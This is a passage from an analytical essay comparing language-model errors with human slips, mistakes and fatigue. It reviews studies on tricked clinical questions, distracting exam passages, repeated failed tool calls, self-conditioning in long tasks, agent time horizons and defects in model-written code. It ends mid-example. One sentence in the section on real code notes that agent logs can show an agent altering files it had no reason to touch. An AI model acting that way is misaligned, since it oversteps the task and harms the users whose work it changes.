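Doctors also rely on familiar patterns. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) presents 100 questions written so that following such a pattern leads to the wrong answer. In one, the patient takes a drug that prevents blood clots, which would normally raise the suspicion of a brain bleed, but this patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%.

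The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the gap is out of date. The pattern of their errors is more informative. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong, DeepSeek-R1 scored 51%, almost the same as its overall score. The questions that were hard for the physicians were therefore no harder than the others for the model, although 20 questions allow only a rough estimate.

In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a design closer to the altered riddles. They built 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions that were nearly identical except for the decisive findings, which pointed to different diseases. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original versions correctly. In 51.9% of those pairs, it gave the same, now wrong, diagnosis for the altered version, and it got both versions right in only 29%. In more than a third of the errors they analysed, GPT-5 had ignored the decisive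 symptom.

These cases were unusually hard because the researchers chose originals in which two diseases were almost equally likely. Physicians checked a sample of the pairs but didn't take the test themselves, so it isn't clear how often the altered findings would mislead a doctor.

Reasoning models now avoid some of these traps. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) found that they did clearly better than ordinary models on variations of simple problems, though their accuracy still varied a good deal between equally difficult versions. Models can also improve without longer reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91% of the original and altered riddles correctly with extended reasoning switched off, while every other model gave inventive answers to more than a third of the altered ones.

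### A distracting passage in an economics exam

Irrelevant information can also lead a solver to make mistakes. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models an exam of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. A second version of each problem added an economically irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. The models answered each version five times with a request for an explanation and five times without.

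The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and by 13.0 points when the prompt asked for an explanation. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the passage. The last column below gives the loss as a share of the answers each group got right without it.

| Type of model | Correct without the passage | Correct with it | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
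| Reasons by default (17 models) | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default (16) | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode (5) | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning gives no protection, because the differences in points lost could easily be due to chance. That conclusion is fair if the loss is measured in points, but the models that reasoned by default lost a smaller share of the problems they could otherwise solve.

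The passage lowered accuracy more on problems that the models considered easy. In separate conversations, they had rated the difficulty of each original problem without solving it. Accuracy fell by 17.6 points in the quarter rated easiest and by 6.1 points in the quarter rated hardest. Part of this difference arose because accuracy could not fall where it was already zero, which was the case for 42% of the combinations of model and problem in the hardest quarter and 14% in the easiest. When Akimitsu kept only the combinations that the model solved at least half the time, the relationship between rated difficulty and the drop in accuracy was half as strong and no longer statistically significant.

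Most of the errors were mistakes rather than slips. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the final answer followed from the written reasoning in about 85% of responses, with or without the passage. Even if the rest were all wrong, at least 70% of the wrong answers given with the passage followed from the reasoning before them. A reviewer who checks only whether the conclusion fits the argument would miss these errors.

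No students took the exam, so we can't tell from it whether models are more distractible than people. Students might be distracted too, because they might well assume that everything in an exam question is there for a reason. There was also no version with neutral filler of the same length, so some of the loss may come from the added length alone. Akimitsu has withheld the problems to keep them out of training data, which makes it harder for others to check that each passage is irrelevant.

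### Repeating a call that has just failed

A model can also pick up something like a habit from its own recent output. A model uses a tool by writing a call, a line of text that tells a program to do something, such as add an event to a calendar. If the call fails, the software around the model usually adds the failed call and the error message to the context, and the model tries again. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether adding this text makes the model less likely to repeat the call.

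Six small models, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, became more likely to choose a call after it had failed. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% afterwards. With software that always picks the most probable token, the models would have produced an exact repeat of the failed call in 19% of cases.

To find the cause, Gumaan also measured the probability after a neutral reply, which acknowledged the call without saying whether it had worked. This splits the total change into two parts:

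copying = log P(call after a neutral reply) − log P(call before any attempt)

meaning = log P(call after an error message) − log P(call after a neutral reply)

For the largest model, the total rise was 13.9, of which copying contributed 11.7 and the meaning of the error message 2.2. Across the six models, copying accounted for 83% of the rise. If the models had used the error message as intended, the contribution from its meaning would have been large and negative. In a separate test on repairing programs, the meaning of the message helped slightly, but copying far outweighed it.

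Text that has appeared once in a document is quite likely to appear again, and a model learns this in training. Some attention heads find an earlier passage that matches the current text and raise the probability of the text that followed it. When the context contains a failed call, these heads can therefore make the model more likely to repeat it, regardless of the error message.

This also explains why telling the model not to repeat failed calls barely changed the probability of repetition. The failed call was still in the context, where the model could copy it. Replacing the call with a brief note that an attempt had failed removed most of the effect, even when the note did not say why.

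Gumaan then let one model with half a billion parameters work through 24 simple office tasks under different arrangements.

| After a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| Keep both, with an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 58% |
| Replace the call with a description of the failure | 16% | 33% |
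| Delete the attempt | 80% | 33% |
| Keep both, but block exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

The instruction raised the number of tasks solved from 10 to 14, though Gumaan couldn't establish why, and the drop in repetition could have been due to chance. Deleting the attempt made repetition much worse because it restored the context that had led to the failed call. The software always chose the most probable token, so the model usually wrote the same call again. These results may not apply to the far larger models behind commercial agents, and within each family of models, the effect was weaker in the larger ones.

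The closest human parallel is perseveration, which means repeating a response after it is no longer appropriate. Psychologists often measure it with a card-sorting test in which the examiner changes the rule without warning and says only whether each card was sorted correctly. Some patients with damage to the frontal lobes keep sorting by the old rule, even while saying that it is wrong. Like the small models, they don't change what they do in response to clear feedback.

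The causes probably differ, though. The patient's old rule and the recipe in Luchins's experiment had both worked before, whereas the failed call never had. For most of the models, it also made little difference whether the message reported failure or success. Deleting a line from the transcript can stop a model's repetition, a remedy that has no equivalent for patients.

### Memory without forgetting

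Human lapses often come from forgetting, which is much less of a problem for a model as long as the text stays in its context. Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. In the digit-span task, people saw digits one at a time and had to repeat the whole sequence. They recalled 6.88 digits on average, while every model recalled sequences of 20 perfectly. The comparison is a little unfair, since the model is more like a person who has written the digits down.

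The researchers wanted models that could stand in for people, for example to predict what a student will remember from a lesson. Telling the models to act like human participants had no effect on digit span. Reminding them that people have limited memory did make some of them fail, but in an unusual way. Of their wrong answers, 87% had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. The models often reproduced the whole sequence with only one or two wrong digits in the middle, as in this example:

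Correct sequence: 6 7 2 6 0 8 2 7 4 9 9

Model's answer: 6 7 2 6 8 8 2 7 4 9 9

People seldom do this. When they got one digit wrong, they also got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for the models. A likely reason is that people who forget a digit often lose their place, so they also misplace or omit the digits that follow.

Wang and colleagues brought the models' scores closer to human scores by making them answer from at most four short notes instead of the original text. The errors still looked unlike human ones, because the models now tended to cut the sequence short. After one wrong digit, the next was wrong 94% of the time. So a model can fail about as often as people do without forgetting the way they do.

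Older work shows that observers can easily mistake another kind of failure for a memory limit. In an n-back task, the participant compares each item, here a letter, with the one n places earlier; the fatigue experiment used the 2-back version. GPT-3.5 did badly at 2-back and 3-back, and an earlier group of researchers concluded that its working memory held about three items, much like a person's. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, examined which letter each model named as the earlier one.

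The weakest models consistently named the letter one place back instead of two, even with detailed instructions and a worked example. They were doing a different task rather than forgetting the right letter. Middling models began correctly and drifted towards 1-back as their errors accumulated. One such model made more 1-back errors when Hu and Lewis inserted some into the record of its earlier answers, much as a failed call makes a model more likely to repeat it. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, still named the right letter 72% of the time at 10-back, after seeing examples of every easier version.

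A model can fail to act on instructions that are in its context. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a short prompt that set out a way of reasoning led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer the car-wash question correctly in all 100 runs. When the same text was placed inside two longer prompts, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with one and 6 of 20 with the other. This looks like a person forgetting an instruction, although the instruction was still in the model's context.

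### Whether a model can make a slip

A slip requires an intention, and the evidence that a model has one is mostly its output. This doesn't rule out slips in models, because people also infer each other's intentions from what they say and do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to attribute intentions to any system if doing so helps to predict its behaviour. On that view, a model makes a slip if it states the right plan and usually carries it out, but on one occasion does something else.

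In 7 of 20 runs with one of the longer car-wash prompts, Sonnet's response mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only 2 of those 7 responses recommended driving. If a person said that the car had to be there and then advised walking, most listeners would call it a slip. However, the researchers scored the responses by searching for set phrases, so they may have misread a few.

Models also correct some of their own errors. Norman took such corrections in people as evidence of a mental process that checks for errors. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step work. On one logic test, though, the ordinary models recovered more often.

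One argument against using the word is that a model produces its stated plan in the same way as its answer. The plan may not describe how the model arrived at the answer, so a right plan followed by a wrong answer may just be two inconsistent pieces of text. A driver who forgets to buy fish, by contrast, had the intention whether or not he stated it, and still has it when he gets home. Observers can also attribute the wrong intention. Anyone who assumed that Hu and Lewis's weakest models were trying to do 2-back would have counted dozens of lapses, when the models were consistently doing 1-back.

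"Slip" is still a reasonable name for a pattern of behaviour if the model gets the same task right in most runs and states the right plan in the run where it fails. Such an error should be fairly easy to catch by running the task again or comparing the answer with the plan. Using the term doesn't mean that anything distracted the model, or that telling it to concentrate would help. Most of the errors in these experiments don't meet both conditions. The economics answers usually followed from faulty reasoning, and the inventive answers to altered riddles look more like rule-based mistakes.

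## Experiments on long tasks and apparent fatigue

Models fail more often on long tasks than on short ones, which can give the impression that they tire. But a system that never changes would also fail more often on long tasks, because every extra step is another chance to err. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects an error, it gets n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is

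n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half, this gives ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) ≈ 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps at which success falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Errors that occur at a constant rate are, on average, spread evenly over a task. At 99% accuracy per step, 63% of 100-step runs contain an error, and in about 62% of those the first error comes in the first 50 steps. Someone who expected fatigue and closely checked only the second half would usually start too late to catch it. Evidence of fatigue has to show that the error rate per step rises as the work goes on, and that the rise has something in common with what happens to tired people.

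### The half-life of an agent

The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's 50% horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's results about as well as the more complicated curve METR had used. On that account, the 50% horizon is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a two-hour task a quarter of the time. If it got through the first hour, its chance of failing in the second would be the same as in the first.

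A constant risk also implies that the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best agent, the two were 15 and 59 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. However, METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that models' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as their 50% horizons. This suggests that the risk is highest early on and then falls. People's success rates declined even more slowly on long tasks. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant risk would give about 6% at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%.

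Gus Hamilton later fitted a curve with an extra shape parameter, which is 1 if the risk of failure is constant, below 1 if it falls during a task and above 1 if it rises. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports his estimates as about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord then gave up the assumption of a constant half-life and concluded that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. Taken literally, the estimates imply the opposite of fatigue in both people and models.

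Zhao shows that the data can't support that conclusion either, because METR's long and short tasks are different tasks. If half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%, average success is 63% on ten-minute tasks, 47% on twenty-minute tasks and 34% on forty-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, success would fall from 63% to 39% and then 15%. The risk in the mixed set seems to fall over time, although it is constant within each task, because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easy half. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. Zhao proves that the same success curve is compatible with a risk that rises within every task, so METR's results could hide a real fatigue effect.

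### The same steps in a longer task

To get round this problem, Zhao compared identical steps in tasks of different lengths. The model received a starting number and two lists. At each step it had to multiply the current number by the next entry in one list, add the next entry in the other, and report the result. Each task had a 24-step version and a 48-step version, with the same first 24 steps. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, attempted both versions of 100 tasks eight times each. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

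Accumulated work is a poor explanation for this difference, because the steps and the work before them were the same in both versions. In a follow-up experiment, most of the loss came from the longer lists in the prompt. Lengthening the lists by 144 tokens, while asking for only 24 results, lowered accuracy by 11.5 percentage points. Asking for all 48 results lowered it by only another 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. In a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the loss.

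The risk of an error also rose within a run. In the first experiment, the share of runs with all 48 steps correct was 49.5 percentage points lower than a constant risk would have produced. So the number of steps alone does not explain the failures, at least for this model and task.

### A running sum over 100 turns

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked for the cause of such a rise with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If the total is 40 and the next word stands for −15, the answer is 25. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total,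 so an early error didn't make every later answer count as wrong.

All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so errors were not just accumulating at a constant rate.

The researchers thought that the growing context might itself make the task harder, or that the model might be reacting to its own earlier errors. To separate these effects, they replaced the record of the model's earlier answers with an artificial one containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If accuracy was lower than at the first turn even with an error-free record, that drop would be due to length, and any further drop as they added errors would be due to the errors.

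Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a record that contained no errors, and it dropped further as the proportion of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this further drop self-conditioning, meaning that a model errs more when its context contains its own earlier errors. They attribute it to training, because a model trained to continue text in the most probable way will continue a record full of errors with more errors. The small models that repeated failed tool calls behaved similarly, but they copied specific text, whereas a model that updates a sum wrongly usually has to produce a new wrong number.

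Larger models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was free of errors, but their accuracy fell too when it contained errors.

Reasoning models did not show self-conditioning. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong as when every one was right. Asking ordinary models to write out their working did not prevent self-conditioning, so the reasoning models' training seems to matter too. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their old answers. Either could explain why the earlier errors had no influence.

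Other remedies worked less well. When the researchers told models to check the previous total before each update, Gemma 3 did better at first but soon filled its context window, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check. Taking a majority vote among several answers at each turn helped only slightly.

Reasoning models can also carry out many steps within one answer. When given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. At a constant error rate, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. Adding numbers is much simpler than office work, where a model may also choose the wrong step. Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. This estimate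 is rough, because an agent may repeat itself only when it has found no better approach.

Self-conditioning, in which an earlier error causes the next one, has no obvious counterpart in human fatigue. People may stop slowing down after an error in long sessions, but that is a different effect.

### Losing count and losing the place

A model can also get worse at one part of a task while still doing another part well. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records to process one at a time, with reasoning switched off. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of giving the code and the sum. The context contained all the model's earlier answers, including the wrong ones. The table gives the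 errors in 20 ledgers.

| Type of error | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a duplicate from 5 or 40 records back | 7 of 120 | 4 of 100 |
| Missed a duplicate from 150 or 300 records back | None to find | 28 of 160 |
| Called a new record a duplicate | 1 of 3,860 | 39 of 3,740 |
| Wrong count of records | 0 | 0 |

Errors in copying and adding stayed fairly stable at about four or five per thousand records, though a moderate rise is possible. The overall increase therefore came from missed duplicates that were far back in the context and from false alarms, which may have become more common because the model had more old codes to confuse with new ones. The model found nearby duplicates as well as before. People on a long watch, by contrast, tend to report fewer signals and raise fewer false alarms.

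The model counted perfectly until Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record. The model then lost count in all 20 ledgers, while its copying and adding hardly changed. Once the count was wrong, it usually stayed wrong. In another test, Serval secretly raised the count by ten in the model's own record, and the model continued from the false number in all 20 ledgers. A person who has lost count may also continue from a wrong number. When a line before each record gave the true count, the model returned to the correct count within two records every time.

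Some reminders did not help. When Serval repeated the task's rules before every record, the model made an error about duplicates within 25 records in each of the eight ledgers tested.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured how well a model follows many instructions over a long answer. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, had to copy lists of up to 10,240 words in no meaningful order while replacing certain words according to up to 256 rules. With short texts and few words to replace, it could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy. Accuracy fell most on the rules near the end of their list, although these were closest to the text.

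Accuracy also fell as the answer went on. Kutomanov defines the model's "fatigue capacity" as the number of words after which position alone would reduce accuracy to 95%, and estimates it at about 3,300. One explanation he offers is that later words are farther from the rules at the top of the prompt. Earlier work he reviews supports this, including a test with conversations of up to 20 turns in which repeating all the instructions at the end raised the share of them that models followed by 22 percentage points.

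In a third of the requests, GPT-4o mini lost its place in the text and skipped, merged or added lines, or stopped early. Doubling the length of the text multiplied the odds of this by about 11. If the risk per line were constant, doubling the length would roughly double the odds when such failures are rare, and triple them when the chance of failure starts at 50%. Kutomanov concludes that the risk grows as the answer progresses. His analysis of where the failures occurred supports this only weakly, because it measures whether the model has lost its place by a given word, which becomes more likely with every word even if the risk never changes. The length of the text may also raise the risk by itself, since longer lists in the prompt lowered accuracy on the same 24 steps in Zhao's experiment.

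### Metrics of "cognitive fatigue"

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, apply the language of fatigue to the inside of the model. They calculate a Fatigue Index at every token from three measurements:

FI = 0.40 × loss of attention + 0.35 × abnormal entropy + 0.25 × drift

Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. The first term rises as less of this weight falls on the prompt. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and the second term rises if entropy leaves a range the researchers consider healthy. Drift is the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt. Each term is scaled to between 0 and 1.

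Two of the three terms would probably rise even in a model that was working perfectly. Attention weights always add up to 1, so as the answer grows, the prompt has to share them with more tokens. A model's internal state also has to change as it moves on to new words. Among the nine models tested, which had 1 to 13 billion parameters, the larger ones didn't drift less.

Most of the results come from OPT-2.7B, a small and now very old model, and no answer was longer than 120 tokens, or roughly 90 words. The index rose sharply within the first five tokens and then levelled off, which is too early to resemble tiredness in a person.

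The index is good at detecting repetitive text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 at picking out the most repetitive quarter of answers to one set of questions. Entropy alone scored 0.95, and repetitive text has low entropy almost by definition, because it is easy to predict. Loss of attention, which has the largest weight in the index, scored 0.31 on its own, which is worse than guessing and suggests that attention to the prompt was higher in the repetitive answers. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge that the index doesn't detect false statements or ignored instructions unless the text is also repetitive.

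They call the name an intentional analogy and warn against taking it literally. Even as an analogy it is misleading because the study doesn't test anything like rest, and "repetition index" would be more accurate. The closest test is in Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues (2026), which describes *Chatsparent*, a demonstration program that can put the prompt back next to the newest text or discard older output. These steps lowered the average index from 0.36 to 0.32 and 0.34, but only for a single question, and the comparison doesn't show whether the answers improved.

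### Whether errors become less systematic

Fatigue might also change the kind of error, since a tired person's errors should be more scattered than those of someone with a misconception. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' errors become more scattered as they reason for longer. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

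error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from one run to the next. The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of the total error that comes from variance. The table shows the calculation for a four-option question whose correct answer is A, using squared differences, one of the versions they tried.

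| Answers in ten runs | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A six times, B four times | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| A six times, B twice, C twice | 0.24 | 0.56 | 70% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning. In programming tasks, it was higher when the agent took more actions. Harder questions also tend to lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers split each question's runs into a shorter and a longer half. Errors were clearly more scattered in the longer half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

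That rules out question difficulty as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show that length causes scattered errors. A model may write more in a given run because it is already confused. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning caused something like fatigue, a larger budget should have lowered accuracy and raised error-incoherence.

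Larger models' errors weren't reliably more or less systematic. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made less scattered errors, but on the hardest ones the scatter stayed the same or grew with size, though that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to their number, as statistical theory predicts, and left the bias unchanged. Repeating a long piece of reasoning is therefore a useful check, whatever causes the scatter. Averaging can't be used on actions an agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

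### Time, lapses and incentives

Human fatigue depends on how long someone has been working. In people, the effect of time spent working is hard to separate from the effect of earlier errors, but Sinha and colleagues could separate the two in models by changing the record of earlier answers. With the same number of earlier answers, a model did worse when more of them were wrong. For the largest models, 100 turns of correct answers did almost no harm, and the number of turns mattered mainly in smaller models.

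Serval came close to testing continuous work directly while checking how reliable the measurements were. The model ran three of the ledgers four times each as part of a chain of runs without a restart, and the number of errors in a ledger varied by at most one. When Serval unloaded the model from memory before every run, repeats of the same ledger always gave the same number of errors. If hours of use wore the model down, errors should have built up in the chained runs.

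Tired people also have momentary lapses, after which they carry on normally. The ledger model's errors in copying and adding look like lapses because they were mostly isolated, but they changed least of all its errors as the task went on. The model was also set to choose the most probable token every time, so it would probably make the same error at the same record if it processed the ledger again, whereas a person usually would not repeat a lapse. The scattered errors that Hägele and colleagues found are more like lapses in this respect, but some of that scatter comes from random sampling, which is there from the first token. Losing count is unlike a lapse because the error persists until something outside the model corrects it.

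None of these experiments tested incentives. A fair test would take one long context and add, near the end of the task, either a promise of a reward for accuracy or a neutral sentence of the same length. It would then repeat the comparison near the beginning. If the promise helped more near the end, the decline would resemble human fatigue in one respect, since rewards can briefly restore tired people's performance. If it helped equally at both points, the promise would just have improved the prompt. In existing experiments on instructions, telling models to check their totals gave uneven results, and repeating the rules of the ledger worsened performance.

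### Whether a fresh context is like rest

Starting a new conversation often helps a model that has begun to fail, and people compare this to taking a break. The best evidence for the comparison is an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns of the running-sum task. The fewer turns it received, the longer it stayed accurate. However, the latest answer in that task contains everything the model needs to continue, while most work also depends on decisions and requirements from much earlier.

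A rested person comes back with more capacity and remembers most of what they were doing, but a model in a fresh context has the same parameters as before and no record of the work except what someone puts into the new prompt. The equivalent of a break is a pause, which leaves the context unchanged.

Models can also recover without a fresh context. The ledger model returned to the correct count within two records, with all the old text still in its context. Kutomanov cites SEQUOR, a 2026 study of 50-turn conversations in which models followed an instruction less reliably as the conversation went on. Replacing the instruction with a new one halfway through restored their original performance, though it then declined faster than before. The length of the conversation therefore didn't prevent them from following a recent instruction.

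A fresh context is more like a change of shift, in which a colleague with the same training takes over with only the notes. It removes irrelevant text and old errors, but the notes can pass errors on. If they give the wrong running total, the next model will probably add to it correctly and still get the wrong answer. If they leave out a failed attempt, the model may repeat it, as the small tool-using model usually did when the software deleted its failed calls. Whoever writes the notes should check their figures against the original documents before handing them over.

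## Errors recorded in real code and agent work

Experimenters choose a task to bring out a particular error, so their results don't show how common that error is in ordinary work. Published code and agent logs are better evidence of that. They can also show damage that a test score leaves out, such as an agent altering a file it had no reason to touch.

These records are hard to interpret because people and models rarely do the same work. If developers give a model the routine functions and keep the hard ones, its code will contain fewer errors for that reason alone. It is also often unclear whether a person or a model wrote the code. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran detectors of machine-written text on eight active software projects. The share of code that looked machine-written fell between 2021 and 2025.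 By the end of that period, Google and Microsoft were attributing a fifth to nearly a third of their code to models. Unless these eight projects are very unusual, the detectors were probably missing a growing share of machine-written code. Ji and colleagues had no code of known authorship from the projects with which to check the detectors.

Published code doesn't show the errors that somebody caught early. When a programmer forgets a bracket, for example, the editor underlines the error and the programmer fixes it in seconds. Published human code has usually been through many such corrections, while a model's raw output is a first draft, so comparing the two makes people look more careful than they are.

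### Two versions of the same function

One way to deal with differing tasks and uncertain authorship is to have models write their own versions of functions that people have already written. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) took 507,044 Python and Java functions from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and had three models write each one from its description. They then ran static analysers, programs that look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) added 280,518 C functions, for a total of 787,562. The second study reuses the Python and Java data, so it doesn't independently confirm the first.

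A "defect" in these studies is a violation of an analyser rule, and the function may still work correctly. To compare languages, the researchers assigned every rule to a category in Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC), a scheme from 1992 that sorts defects by the kind of correction they need. For example, an unused input is an assignment defect, and a missing check for errors is a checking defect.

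| | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions with a defect | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| Java functions with a defect | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| C functions with a defect | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| Average lines, Python | 12.8 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| Average lines, Java | 14.1 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| Average lines, C | 26.4 | 14.5 | 7.1 | 12.5 |

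The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20b for C. All the models wrote much shorter functions than people did, with fewer branches. The average number of independent paths through a function was 4.0 for people and 2.5 for models in Python, 3.7 and 2.2 in Java, and 6.0 and 3.3 in C. Because the models' functions are shorter, a similar share of defective functions means more defects per line. In Java, the totals give about 65 defects per thousand lines for people and 81 for both GPT-3.5 and Qwen. Improta and colleagues think the models' code is short because it leaves out error handling and unusual cases. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether the functions matched their descriptions.

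The types of defect differed more than the totals. In Java, people's most common defects included overly complex branching and creating new objects inside loops. The models more often left inputs unused or left in debugging commands that print messages to the screen. In Python, 47% of the defects in human code were violations of one rule, which forbids using parts of an object whose names mark them as internal. Programmers often break that convention on purpose, so the most common defect in human code may be neither a slip nor a mistake.

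Unused inputs were the models' most common defect in Python. There were 27,000 in the human code, 33,000 in GPT-3.5's, 112,000 in DeepSeek's and 213,000 in Qwen's. Missing context may explain many of them, though they resemble the lapses of a writer who forgot an input halfway through. The researchers gave DeepSeek and Qwen the first line of the human function, which lists its inputs, but not the rest of the project, which explained what those inputs were for. GPT-3.5's code came from an earlier dataset whose prompts were based on the function's description, and it left far fewer inputs unused. A new employee given the same information as DeepSeek and Qwen might also leave inputs unused.

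Security problems varied by programming language. In Python, GPT-3.5's code had 13,419 places where an attacker might be able to run commands on the computer, compared with 2,243 in the human code. In C, the human code had more of the most serious findings than any model's code (13,565 compared with 5,941 to 11,491), mainly because of operations that can write past the end of a block of memory.

These studies don't show whether models write code like junior developers, because neither separates the human authors by experience. The Python and Java functions came from a collection that ranked projects by popularity, so the authors were probably more experienced than the average programmer, and other people had probably reviewed much of their work. A proper test would have beginners and professionals write the same functions from the same descriptions, then compare the models' first drafts with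 both.

Much of the difference may also be out of date. Improta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, 600 of the tasks on which the older models had produced several defects. Its functions were 79% to 99% as long as the human ones, depending on the language. It produced 933 defects, compared with 947 for the human programmers, in a similar mix of ODC categories. Its code still had security findings on 30.2% of tasks, compared with 22.7% for the human code. Short functions full of unused inputs seem to be a trait of certain older models. But similar totals don't mean that Opus 4.8 and the human programmers made errors in the same functions.

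### Missing imports and invented functions

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examined 86,726 programs that had definitely failed, whereas analysers flag code that might cause trouble. Seven models wrote the programs in C, C++, Java and Rust to solve programming-contest problems. About 53,000 didn't compile, meaning the computer couldn't translate them into a form it could run, and about 34,000 crashed while running.

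When code failed to compile, the most common cause was usually basic. In C++, 57% of the compilation errors were missing imports, the lines at the top of a program that make existing functions available. In Java, 43% were mismatched types, such as combining an ordinary number with a special kind of large number. These rates vary widely between models. On the C++ problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash made 532 import errors, while gpt-oss-120b, the most recent of the seven models, made one.

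A missing import looks like a lapse, a routine step that somebody forgot. People forget imports too, but their editor or compiler flags the omission at once. When Nogueira and colleagues showed the models the results of failed tests, about 80% of the missing imports disappeared within two further attempts, but only 12% of those programs then passed all the tests. Most of them therefore had other errors too, and counting their failures as lapses would hide those errors.

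The error people most often call peculiar to models is inventing a function. Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 126 studies for *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* and attribute a substantial share of the bugs to such hallucinations. In the contest programs, calls to functions that the program never defined made up 17% of compilation errors in C and between 1% and 7% in the other languages. Some of these may be helper functions that the model failed to write rather than functions it invented. Another 3% to 5% of errors were attempts to use a nonexistent part of an object.

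Here is an invented example of that last kind in Python, which is supposed to calculate an average price:

```python
prices = [4, 7, 9]
average = prices.mean()
```

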